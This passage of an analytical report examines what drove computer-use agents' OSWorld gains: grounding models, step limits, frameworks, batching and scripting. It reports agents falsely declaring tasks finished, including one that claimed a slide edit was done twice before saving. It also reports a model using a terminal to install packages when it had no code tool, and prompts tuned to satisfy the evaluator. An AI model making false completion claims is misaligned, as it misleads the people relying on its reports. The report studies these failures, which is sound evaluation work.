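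| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 33.4 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 28.0 |

Each score comes from one run, but even the smallest difference is about eight times its standard error. With 15 steps, o3 and Jedi together did far better than o3 alone did with 100. The difference is smaller at 100 steps because o3 alone was still improving, perhaps by retrying clicks it had missed.

These 28 to 33 points are an upper estimate of what better grounding contributed, because the scaffold changed too. With Jedi, o3 described each action in words and Jedi supplied the coordinates, which required different prompts. XLANG Lab credits frameworks as well as grounding models with greatly improving the results of reasoning models. Jedi's training on OSWorld screens may also have helped.

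o3 also had no specific training for computer use, so it had more to gain from a grounding model than a native agent would. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 43.9% on its own with 50 steps. Jedi could not have added 33 points to that score unless Claude's planning was much better than o3's.

Xie, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 5.0% alone and 22.7% with 15 steps and Jedi-7B, a model that locates screen elements. That is a gain of 17.7 points. In 2024, the accessibility tree, which supplies positions directly, had added only about 6 points to GPT-4o's score. The tree may have helped less because it is long and has gaps, but some of Jedi's advantage could come from other changes to the agent.

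Together, the GPT-4o and o3 results give a rough comparison of grounding with planning. The scores with Jedi are for 100 steps on the corrected tasks.

| Planner | Alone | With Jedi-7B | Gain from Jedi (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 29.3% | 24.3 |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 28.0 |
| Gain from o3 (points) | 18.0 | 21.7 | |

Of the 46 points between GPT-4o alone and o3 with Jedi, the grounding model accounts for 24 to 28 and the better planner for 18 to 22. This split probably overstates grounding's share, because GPT-4o's 5.0% score predates the corrected tasks and the model might have scored higher with 100 steps. Still, grounding was clearly a major obstacle for general models in 2025, and a small specialized model removed much of it.

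### How the bottleneck moved

Good grounding was not enough for a high OSWorld score, even in 2025. The table compares accuracy on the two grounding tests with verified OSWorld scores at 100 steps. OpenAI's grounding scores are for Operator, and its OSWorld score is for the developer version of its computer-use model.

| Agent | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.6% | 46.5% | 3.9% |
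| UI-TARS-72B | 38.1% | 57.1% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 36.6% | 40.6% | 30.5% |
| Jedi-7B, with o3 planning on OSWorld | 39.5% | 54.1% | 51.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B located screen elements more accurately than OpenAI's model on both tests but completed hardly any OSWorld tasks. UI-TARS-72B beat Jedi on OSWorld-G, but its OSWorld score was about half that of Jedi with o3. These agents mainly lacked planning ability or training on whole tasks.

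Replacing Jedi with a different grounding model made little difference to o3's score. GTA1 with o3 scored 2.0 points lower than Jedi with o3 at 50 steps and 2.1 points higher at 100, although GTA1 could also run code and choose among several proposed actions at each step. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in GTA1 raised the score by 10.3 points. On live websites, too, Operator struggled mainly with filters and sorting options rather than misplaced clicks.

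By 2026, the leading native models rarely failed at basic clicking. OSWorld-Pro, which checks progress within each task, measured how often different kinds of action moved an agent closer to its current subgoal. The table gives Zhilin Wang and NVIDIA colleagues' results for eight models, counting only achievable subgoals.

| Model | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
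| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

These figures are shares of steps, so they are not directly comparable with the 75% of failed attempts that included a misclick in 2024. A click can also land where the agent aimed and still achieve nothing because the plan was wrong. The results are somewhat uncertain because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was noticeably less reliable than people at deciding whether a step made progress.

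Locating the right screen element no longer seems to be the main weakness of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If it were, their clicks should succeed much less often than their keystrokes, which don't require finding a point on the screen. Claude's success rate for clicks is only 4 points lower than for keystrokes, and GPT's is 13 points higher. Accurate clicking also doesn't guarantee finished tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B clicks about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash but completed 32.1% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 59.0%.

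Models still struggle with dragging, which requires two accurate positions instead of one. The best model made progress on only 76.8% of dragging steps. Claude's rate rose from 41.0% with Opus 4.7 to 74.3% with Opus 4.8, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically on pointer movements.

MiniMax M3 still has a clear grounding problem: its clicks score 39 points below its keystrokes. In one attempt, it repeatedly missed a window's close button. Its verified OSWorld score of 75.2%, above the human figure, was a poor guide to how accurately it would click elsewhere. OSWorld-Pro uses less familiar programs and desktops, where a model trained mostly on standard Ubuntu screens might misjudge positions. The misses could also come from a mismatch between the model's coordinates and the test software's.

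## How much came from allowing more steps

An agent fails a task if it runs out of steps before producing the required result. GPT-4 was allowed 15 steps when it set the first OSWorld record, while every verified agent that scored above the human success rate was allowed 100. Some of the rise in scores could therefore come from higher step limits.

### Why the step budget limits the score

Agents need spare steps because they make mistakes. Opening the wrong menu costs one step, closing it costs another, and an agent that doesn't notice the error at once loses more. If a task needs $n$ actions and the agent takes $k$ steps for each necessary action, it can finish within a budget of $S$ steps only if

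$$n \le \frac{S}{k}$$

Abhyankar and colleagues found in 2025 that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The table shows the longest task, measured in necessary steps, that an agent at each end of this range could finish.

| Step budget | Agent taking 1.4 times the necessary steps | Agent taking 2.7 times the necessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 actions | 5 actions |
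| 50 | 35 actions | 18 actions |
| 100 | 71 actions | 37 actions |

The median OSWorld task needs six actions, so with a limit of 15 steps the less efficient agent would run out of steps on at least half the tasks. With 50 steps, it would run out on only slightly more than 12%, since about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, according to Epoch AI. Another 50 steps would be enough for at most a further tenth of the tasks. These estimates are rough because the same agent can be efficient on one task and take many detours on another.

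### Two scores for one model

Anthropic reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% when allowed 15 steps and 22.0% when allowed 50, which gives an early measure of how much extra steps help. The prompt also changed, so the extra steps probably account for somewhat less than the full 7.1 points.

The model card breaks both scores down by type of task. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of completed tasks.

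| Type of task | Tasks | Completed with 15 steps | Completed with 50 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 117 | 9 | 21 | +12 |
| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Browser, mail and media | 78 | 13 | 19 | +6 |
| Several applications | 101 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Operating system | 24 | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| All | 369 | 55 | 81 | +26 |

Office tasks gained the most, which fits the action counts. The average spreadsheet task needs 13.6 actions, so a budget of 15 leaves almost none to spare for correcting mistakes. Operating-system tasks average 4.9 actions, so they had little to gain from a larger budget. The loss of three there could be due to chance or the new prompt.

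### Verified scores at 15, 50 and 100 steps

XLANG Lab ran many agents at several step budgets for the July 2025 leaderboard, and later entries often used several budgets too. The scores below come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Most are from a single run, but OpenCUA-32B had three runs at each budget.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Change from 15 to 50 (points) | Change from 50 to 100 (points) |
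|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% | +8.7 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | +12.7 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | +15.2 | +4.8 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | +5.3 | −0.8 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% | +4.4 | +0.7 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% | +15.2 | +1.8 |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% | +16.6 | +3.5 |

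All seven agents improved clearly between 15 and 50 steps. Beyond 50 steps, four of them changed by less than a point or got worse. Two single runs can differ by about 4 points by chance, so Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 2.5 points may be due to chance, and CoACT-1's gain of 3.5 points is also uncertain. With 150 steps, CoACT-1, which can write code as well as click, scored 60.8%, completing only about three more tasks than at the previous step limit.

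OpenAI said in January 2025 that its agent performed better when allowed more steps. In XLANG Lab's tests of the developer version, performance improved only up to 50 steps. Among the models tested that July, o3 working alone was the clearest exception and was still improving at 100 steps.

Extra steps can also lower an agent's success rate. An agent that has the right result at step 50 but hasn't stopped would pass with a 50-step budget, but with 100 steps it could go on to undo its own work. This may have happened to OpenCUA-7B, whose average over three runs fell from 28.2% at 50 steps to 26.6% at 100, a larger drop than expected from its run-to-run variation.

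Newer models make better use of a large step budget. Among Claude models, going from 15 to 100 steps added 8.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.2 for Sonnet 4 and 20.0 for Sonnet 4.5. Two frameworks from late 2025 also kept improving after 50 steps. Lybic's Maestro gained 5.0 points and UiPath's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 gained 2.7.

The share of progress that came from allowing more steps depends on which model we use to measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 100 steps scored 35.8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 15. The larger step budget accounts for 24% of that difference if we measure its effect on the older model, and 56% if we measure it on the newer one. After October 2025, the leading single models all had 100 steps, so a higher limit explains none of their rise from 62.9% to 86.0%.

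### What agents do with the extra steps

Many failed attempts end well before the step limit. Abhyankar and colleagues calculated how much of its step allowance each agent used on tasks it failed. Dividing that by the failure rate gives an average of 22 steps out of 50 for a failed attempt by Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, and 38 out of 100 for UI-TARS-1.5. These agents often gave up or mistook the task for finished, and a higher limit would not help these attempts.

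*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) used OSWorld to test four small open models that people can run on their own hardware, with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. The two Qwen3-VL models improved somewhat up to 50 steps, but there was little gain otherwise, while the cost kept rising. Among the larger Qwen model's failures, extra steps reduced the number of attempts that hit the limit but increased the number in which the agent wrongly declared success.

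Letting the models see their earlier screenshots helped more than giving them extra steps. The average success rate was about 18% with only the current screenshot, more than 25% with one earlier screenshot and 28.6% with four, then fell to 27.2% with eight. Extra steps would not have helped the agent in one example, which had no history and kept clicking the same menu items because it could not check whether its last action had worked.

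On longer tasks, however, 100 steps can be far too few. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 hard ones. The share it completed perfectly rose from about 44% with 100 steps to 59.5% with 150 and 76.5% with 200, and 14.5% of the runs still exceeded the limit. On a much harder set of long tasks in *Gym-Anything* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate was 2.0% with 50 steps, 2.5% with 100 and 11.5% with 2,000. Adding an auditor that checked the agent's work and pointed out missed parts raised the rate to 14.0% with the same limit, so some of the remaining failures came from the agent stopping too early.

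GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing on OSWorld 2.0 when the step limit rose from 150 to 500, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). It used about 95 steps per task on average, so the limit rarely affected it.

### Success rates ignore time

The efficiency-weighted score that Abhyankar and colleagues calculated for OSWorld agents is

$$\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{t_{\text{exp}}}{t_{\text{actual}}}$$

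where $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the number of steps a person needs and $t_{\text{actual}}$ is the number the agent took. An agent that completes a six-action task in 15 steps gets 0.4 for it instead of 1.

Weighting the scores can change which agent ranks higher. UI-TARS-1.5, which had twice the step budget of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, had a slightly higher success rate (42.5% to 41.4%) but a lower weighted score (23.7% to 28.2%). InfantAgent, another framework, had the largest relative drop among the leading agents, from a success rate of 35.3% to a weighted score of 13.3%.

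Steps take time mainly because the model has to plan actions and check their results. In tests of Agent S2 with GPT-4.1, this took 75% to 94% of the total time, while clicking and taking screenshots took only a few percent. The prompt also grows with every step because it includes the history, so late steps can take three times as long as early ones. The agent took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. People's median time on OSWorld tasks was under two minutes.

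Newer models may be faster, but the published results would not show it because the leaderboard lists only the maximum number of steps, not the average number or the time taken. Late steps are the slowest, so doubling the step limit can more than double the wait on a task that uses every step. A user might reasonably prefer an agent that succeeds a little less often but fails quickly.

Many of the model calls are also unnecessary. A person can click a spreadsheet cell, type a formula and fill the column after looking at the screen once. When Abhyankar and colleagues counted each such group of actions as one step, the average spreadsheet task fell from 13.6 steps to 5.9 and the average operating-system task from 4.9 to 3.8. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had a weighted score of 17.4% by this stricter standard.

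### How much work fits into 100 steps

Some newer agents look at the screen once and then send several tool calls, such as clicks, keystrokes or commands, in a single step. Their developers call this batching. The model can also reason at length before it acts, which adds output tokens but no steps. A step budget doesn't limit the number of actions in a batch or the amount of reasoning.

*OSWORLD 2.0* shows how much this matters by running two Claude models both with batching and with one action per step. The figures below are averages per task with a limit of 500 steps, and the calls per step are calculated from those averages.

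| Model | Setting | Steps | Tool calls | Calls per step | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 103 | 481.8 | 4.7 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One action per step | 190.5 | 190.5 | 1.0 | 259,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 160.7 | 597.1 | 3.7 | 150,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One action per step | 318.4 | 318.4 | 1.0 | 150,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 95.2 | 149.8 | 1.6 | 37,100 |

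At these rates, 100 steps would allow Claude Opus 4.8 about 470 actions with batching and 100 without. Batching nearly halved the model's steps but made it take 2.5 times as many actions, so it did more than fit the same actions into fewer steps. The exact ratio for Opus 4.7 is uncertain, because the paper's text gives about 190 steps for the batched version instead of 160.7.

Batching saves time, but the agent doesn't see the screen between the actions in a batch. If the first click fails to open a menu, later clicks may land on the wrong thing.

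A tight step limit can make an agent that takes one action at a time look much weaker than it is. With a 500-step limit, Opus 4.7 without batching and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, at 49.1% and 49.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists them at 20.3% and 46.7% with a 150-step limit. Opus 4.7 normally took 318 steps per task in this setting, so the lower limit must have cut off much of its work.

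The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard doesn't list the number of actions per step either. GBOX Agent scored 64.2% there with 15 steps, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with 100, so it must have taken very direct routes or combined several actions in a step. Agents that write code can also replace a long series of clicks with one script, which may be why AutoGLM-OS scored 46.9% with 15 steps and only 1.1 points more with 50.

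Batching could therefore have allowed the newest Claude models more actions per task than Sonnet 4.5, but this probably had little effect on their OSWorld scores. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports an average of about 30 steps per task for the original benchmark, well below the limit, and CoACT-1 gained less than a point from going beyond 100 steps. Extra actions are unlikely to explain more than a few of the 23 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

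## How much came from the software around the model

The scaffold determines what a model sees at each step, what it remembers from earlier steps and when it may stop. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 33 points higher inside the Agent S2.5 framework than alone, with the same 100 steps and without running code. Most of that gain probably came from grounding, since the Jedi grounding model had raised o3's score by 28 points. The rest of Agent S2.5's software added perhaps 5 points.

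### What a scaffold adds

The simplest scaffold sends the model a screenshot and carries out the action in its reply. More elaborate ones make extra model calls, each with its own prompt, to prevent common failures.

One such failure is losing track of a long task as screenshots fill the prompt. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce framework that summarises the oldest part of the history when the prompt nears its limit. It also repeats a checklist of the remaining steps at every turn. For some subtasks, the main agent starts a helper that begins with an empty history and sends back a short report.

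Memory can also carry over from one task to the next. *Hippo* (2026), unrelated to Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, stores lessons from repeated attempts and adds short notes to later prompts. On WebArena, the notes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% to 72.9% and its cost per task from $1.93 to $2.17. In a longer test, other memory systems eventually did worse than an agent with no memory.

Agents often declare success too early. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has the model list what must be visible on screen when the task is finished. Once the model judges that every condition is met, a second model call checks the screen and recent actions against the original instruction, and can make the agent continue.

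In one OSWorld task, the agent had to make a presentation's slide number red. It changed one master slide, the template that sets the look of other slides, and declared the task done. The checker rejected the result because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then used a search tool, read that a presentation can have several master slides, and found the one it had missed. It declared the task done again without saving, and saved the file only after the checker rejected the result a second time.

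The checker in *StateAct* inspects saved files and application data instead of relying on the screen. It does not receive the main agent's account of its work, so a confident false claim can't affect its verdict. In one task it found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it could not independently determine that a value was wrong.

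Agents also get stuck repeating an action that does nothing. In VLAA-GUI, if the same action has no visible effect twice, the agent has to switch methods, for example from a menu to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, it has to change its whole approach. After every action, another model call reviews the recent steps (developers call this reflection) and can ban an action that the agent keeps repeating.

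### Agent S2 and Agent S3

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the company Simular that divides the work between a manager and a worker. The manager splits the instruction into subgoals, and the worker chooses the actions for each one. The worker passes each action to one of three grounding tools. A vision model finds buttons and other elements, a text-recognition program finds the exact start and end of a phrase, and a third tool writes values directly into spreadsheet cells. After every subgoal, the manager uses the new screen to revise the rest of the plan.

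On the original OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.5% with 15 steps and 26.0% with 50 when it used Anthropic's software. Inside Agent S2, it scored 27.0% and 34.5% with the same step limits. However, XLANG Lab later ran the model without Agent S2 on the corrected tasks, and it scored 27.1% and 35.8%. Together, the corrections and the lab's new Claude software raised the model's score about as much as Agent S2 had.

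Agashe and colleagues also compared two versions of the manager on a sample of 65 tasks, one that replanned after every subgoal and one that replanned only after a failure. Replanning after every subgoal raised the success rate by 4.6 points with 15 steps and 6.2 points with 50. Those gains amount to three and four tasks, so they could be due to chance. Both versions had a manager, so the test did not show whether the agent needed one.

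Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the manager when they built Agent S3. They measured the effect with GPT-5 and 100 steps.

| Version | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with manager and worker | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Removing the manager raised the success rate by 9.1 points, cut model calls by 44% and halved the time. The complete Agent S3 also has a coding agent, which probably explains most of the remaining 4.7 points of the gain. Overall, model calls fell by 52% and time by 62%.

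A manager can hinder the worker because it writes subgoals before the worker has seen the relevant screens. If a menu lacks the expected option, the worker may keep pursuing an outdated subgoal until it gives up and returns control. Without a manager, the model has the whole instruction and its own history at every step, so it can change its plan immediately. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that a separate planner is unnecessary because current models understand graphical interfaces well and can keep a short plan in context.

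That explanation is plausible, but the ablation used only GPT-5, so it does not show that a weaker model would have needed the manager. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might also have done better without one. Simular's team had already left the manager out on AndroidWorld, where tasks are shorter. *StateAct* offers some further support. Claude Opus 4.8 could delegate work to helpers but did so on only 7 of 108 tasks, and none of the helpers used their own ability to delegate.

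Some of Agent S3's prompts also suit OSWorld specifically. They give the coding agent the test machine's password and tell it to edit the open file in place and leave headers and formatting alone. They tell the main agent to close and reopen a program after code has changed its file. Most of these instructions are useful for any office job, but they also help the agent produce the exact file that an evaluator expects, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

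### Claude Opus 4.5 in four frameworks

Four frameworks have verified results with Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps. The breakdown by type of task comes from Han and colleagues. Agent S3's scores are averages over five runs, and the others come from one run each.

| | Agent S3 | UiPath | HIPPO | VLAA-GUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding actions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All tasks | 66.0% | 67.1% | 74.5% | 76.3% |
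| Operating system | 75.0% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Office documents | 75.5% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| Browser, mail and media | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.8% |
| VS Code and GIMP | 58.4% | 73.5% | 95.9% | 83.7% |
| Several applications | 57.4% | 53.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |

The best and worst frameworks scored 10.3 points apart. The ability to run code can't explain the whole difference, because Agent S3 can run code and still scored slightly below UiPath's agent, which can't.

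HIPPO completed about 31 more tasks than Agent S3, 18 of them in VS Code and GIMP. It completed 47 of the 49 tasks in those two programs, more than any general improvement in planning or memory would likely produce. Its developers may have given it tools or instructions that suit those programs especially well.

Opus 4.5 has no verified score without a framework, so the table shows how the frameworks differ but not how much each adds to the model.

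Han and colleagues credit VLAA-GUI's result to its completion check, loop breaker and search tool, but the grounding model, which finds the screen elements, also mattered. VLAA-GUI scored 74.9% with ByteDance's Seed 1.8 as the grounding model and 76.3% with MAI-UI. HIPPO, using the same main model and MAI-UI, scored only 1.8 points lower than VLAA-GUI, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What the separate parts contribute

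The best evidence for VLAA-GUI's three additions comes from tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 69.2% with only a coding agent and a grounding model, and 71.7% with the full framework, a gain of 2.5 points. Both tests used the same grounding, actions and step budget. The table shows the results when Han and colleagues removed one part at a time.

| Version | Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, Windows, 100 steps |
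|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 71.7% | 63.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Without the completion check | 68.8% | 66.0% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Without the loop breaker | 71.6% | 58.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| Without search | 70.0% | 62.5% | 65.8% | 53.9% |

Most of the OSWorld differences are smaller than 4 points, and two runs can differ by that much by chance. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with only the completion check removed than with all three parts removed. The check seems to have hurt Gemini 3 Flash with a 50-step limit, perhaps because refused attempts used up steps that the agent needed.

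The effects are larger on Windows Agent Arena, where the completion check added 9.7 points and search added 7.1. Agents may have had less practice on Windows, which could make a tutorial or a completion check more useful there. The full framework scored 61.0%, higher than the 56.6% that Agent S3 reached with three attempts per task.

The completion check fixes only a small part of the problem it addresses. For Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the number of tasks that ended in a false claim of success from 105 to 91, and about 92% of the remaining failures ended that way. The loop breaker had little room to help Sonnet, which wasted only 3.2% of its steps in loops without it and 2.1% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, which loops about twice as often, the share fell from 4.9% to 2.8%.

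Extra checks also add model calls. On a sample of 60 OSWorld tasks, a basic agent with Gemini 3 Flash made 28 calls per task and scored 65.1%. With the completion check alone, it made at least 89 calls per task and scored 67.2%, a gain of about one task. With all three parts, it scored 77.2% and made only 47 calls per task, presumably because search and loop recovery shortened many attempts. The 12-point gain over the basic agent is about seven tasks, so its size is uncertain.

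Han and colleagues then added the same three parts to CoACT-1, another framework, and its score on the 60 tasks rose from 65.1% to 70.3%. That suggests the parts can help other agents too, but the gain is only about three tasks.

### The frameworks' shrinking lead

The best verified framework's lead over the best single model shrank from 17 points in August 2025 (60.8% against 43.9%) to 4.2 points a year later (90.2% against 86.0%). In the 2025 comparison, the framework, CoACT-1, had 150 steps and the model, Claude Sonnet 4, had 50. With 100 steps each, the lead was 18.5 points.

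In both years, the best framework failed 30% less often than the best single model. Its lead in percentage points shrank largely because both kinds of agent had come much closer to 100% success.

Neither lead measures what the software added to a given model, because CoACT-1 used several OpenAI models and Intelligence Indeed's entry does not name its model. The next table compares each model's score alone with its score inside a framework. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores are for the original tasks with 50 steps. The scores for Opus 4.8 and SFR-CUA, a 31-billion-parameter Salesforce model, come from the developers' summary of *StateAct*.

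| Model | Alone | Framework | Inside the framework | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | Agent S2 | 34.5% | +8.5 |
| o3 | 23.0% | Agent S2.5 | 56.0% | +33.0 |
| SFR-CUA | 66.9% | StateAct | 81.1% | +14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | VLAA-GUI | 71.7% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Pointer Agent | 81.5% | +9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.9% | StateAct | 81.9% | +1.0 |

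StateAct raised the smaller model's score by 14.2 points and Opus 4.8's by 1.0, which left the two nearly equal. This suggests that a good framework can make up for a weaker model on OSWorld, and that the strongest models already do most of what the framework provides.

But the gain for Opus 4.8 seems to be small only on OSWorld. In the same tests, StateAct raised the model's score from 41.6% to 50.6% on Windows Agent Arena and from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld. Opus 4.8 had more room to improve on those benchmarks, and Anthropic may have tuned its own software mainly for desktops like OSWorld's. StateAct also works mostly through code, so these gains don't come only from planning, memory and checking.

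Sonnet 4.6 did no better inside VLAA-GUI than the 72.1% it scored alone. Han and colleagues point out that the 72.1% is not a proper control, because in that run the model used Anthropic's own computer-use tools and could crop the screen to see details. Replacing those tools with a general framework may have lowered the score about as much as the framework's other parts raised it.

### One model, several scores

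A model working alone still needs software to take screenshots, offer it tools and limit how much it writes. Anthropic revised that software, which changed the scores of several Claude models.

Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.7's OSWorld-Verified score from 78.0% to 82.8% after fixing a bug in the zoom tool and increasing the maximum number of tokens, according to the AI software company Vellum and LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results. LLM Stats records the earlier score. Vellum reports the later score and the two changes, citing the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, published on 28 May (Anthropic, 2026).

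A zoom tool gives the model a more detailed view of part of the screen, so a faulty one could leave small text unreadable. A tight token limit could cut the model off before it finishes reasoning or writes its next action. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

Opus 4.8's 83.4% is 5.4 points above Opus 4.7's score before the revision but only 0.6 points above its revised score. Nearly 90% of the apparent improvement therefore came from the test software.

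Revising Claude Mythos Preview's score from 79.6% to 85.4% also moves it from 3.8 points behind Opus 4.8 to 2.0 points ahead. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* lists the original score.

A comparison Google published in June 2026 also gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the higher score, listing it at 78.4% rather than the 72.1% from its official run, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The article gives no reason for the difference, but 78.4% is almost the same as Anthropic's revised score, so the most likely cause is the same change of software.

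These revisions reduce how much some frameworks appear to add. Pointer Agent scored 83.6% with Opus 4.7, 5.6 points above Anthropic's first score for the model alone and 0.8 points above the revised one. With Sonnet 4.6, the revision cuts Pointer's lead from 9.4 points to 3.1. Anthropic got most of the same gain by repairing a tool and letting the model write more, though Pointer's framework may still be a good one.

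## Code and terminal use on tasks meant for graphical interfaces

All seven verified frameworks that score above the human figure can run code as well as click. One script, or one command typed into a terminal (a window that accepts text commands), can replace dozens of clicks. Some of the rise in scores could therefore come from agents avoiding the graphical interface rather than getting better at using it.

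### One spreadsheet, two methods

In one OSWorld task that Epoch AI describes, a spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice Calc, and the agent has to fill every empty cell between B1 and E30 with the contents of the cell above.

The obvious way to do this by hand is to click the filled cell above each gap, copy it, select the blank cells below and paste. That takes four actions per gap, so a sheet with ten gaps needs 40 actions, plus one to save. The cells are small targets, and a single misplaced paste overwrites a value that should have stayed.

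An agent that can run code might write this instead:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("sheet.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save("sheet.xlsx")
```

The script uses openpyxl, a free Python package for editing spreadsheets. It fills each empty cell in columns B to E with the value from the cell above. Because it works from top to bottom, consecutive blank cells in a column also get the right value. The agent still has to find out which file is open, but it doesn't have to click any cells.

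The evaluator compares the saved file with a reference file. The saved file doesn't record how the values were entered, so both methods earn the same mark. A person might also fill the gaps with formulas, while the script writes plain values. XLANG Lab improved its spreadsheet checks in 2025 to handle both formulas and plain values.

Code can also check the results of tasks in WebArena and AndroidWorld, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out. *CLI-Anything* (2026) infers from this that code can often produce the work it can check.

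Scripts can also fail. When a script edits a spreadsheet that is open in Calc, the Calc window still holds the old version, and many OSWorld evaluators save the open window before they copy the file. That save could overwrite all the script's changes, which is probably why Agent S3 is prompted to close and reopen a program after code has changed its file.

### How much of OSWorld code can do

Epoch AI's reviewers sorted all 361 tasks in the benchmark by whether an agent needs the graphical interface. They judged that about 15% (roughly 54 tasks) need only a terminal. In a further 30% (roughly 108 tasks), most clearly those involving spreadsheets, an agent can replace much of the intended interface work with terminal commands and Python scripts. Code is little help on the remaining tasks, about 55% of the benchmark.

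One reviewer classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. They estimate what an agent could do with code rather than counting what agents did.

Some of the terminal tasks are plainly meant to be done with code, such as one in which a user asks for help force-quitting a frozen LibreOffice Writer from the command line. The intended method is less clear in others. An agent can install a VS Code extension from a file with one command or through the program's menus, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

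Epoch AI also found that models without a code tool sometimes used code anyway. A model that controls the mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. In one task, the agent had to collect contact details from several documents into an Excel table. Claude Sonnet 4 had no code tool, but it installed openpyxl and pandas, two Python packages for handling tables. Epoch AI did not measure how often this happens.

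A "No" in the OSWorld leaderboard's "Coding action" column means that the agent had no separate channel for running code, but it may still have run code by typing commands into a terminal. Yutori keeps a second table for models without coding actions or the accessibility tree, but that table also doesn't distinguish clicking from typing terminal commands.

### CoACT-1: a programmer and an interface operator

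The best controlled test of what code adds comes from Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*. Their system has three parts:

- The orchestrator, which runs on OpenAI's o3, splits the task into subtasks and decides who gets each one. It never touches the computer itself.
- The programmer, on the smaller o4-mini, writes Python or Bash scripts. It reads the output or error message after each script and can revise its code for up to 20 rounds.
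- The interface operator, on OpenAI's computer-use-preview, looks at screenshots and clicks or types, for up to 25 steps per subtask.

When the programmer or operator finishes, another model summarises what it did. The orchestrator receives the summary and a new screenshot, then chooses the next subtask.

Song and colleagues ran the system on OSWorld with only the programmer, with only the operator and with both.

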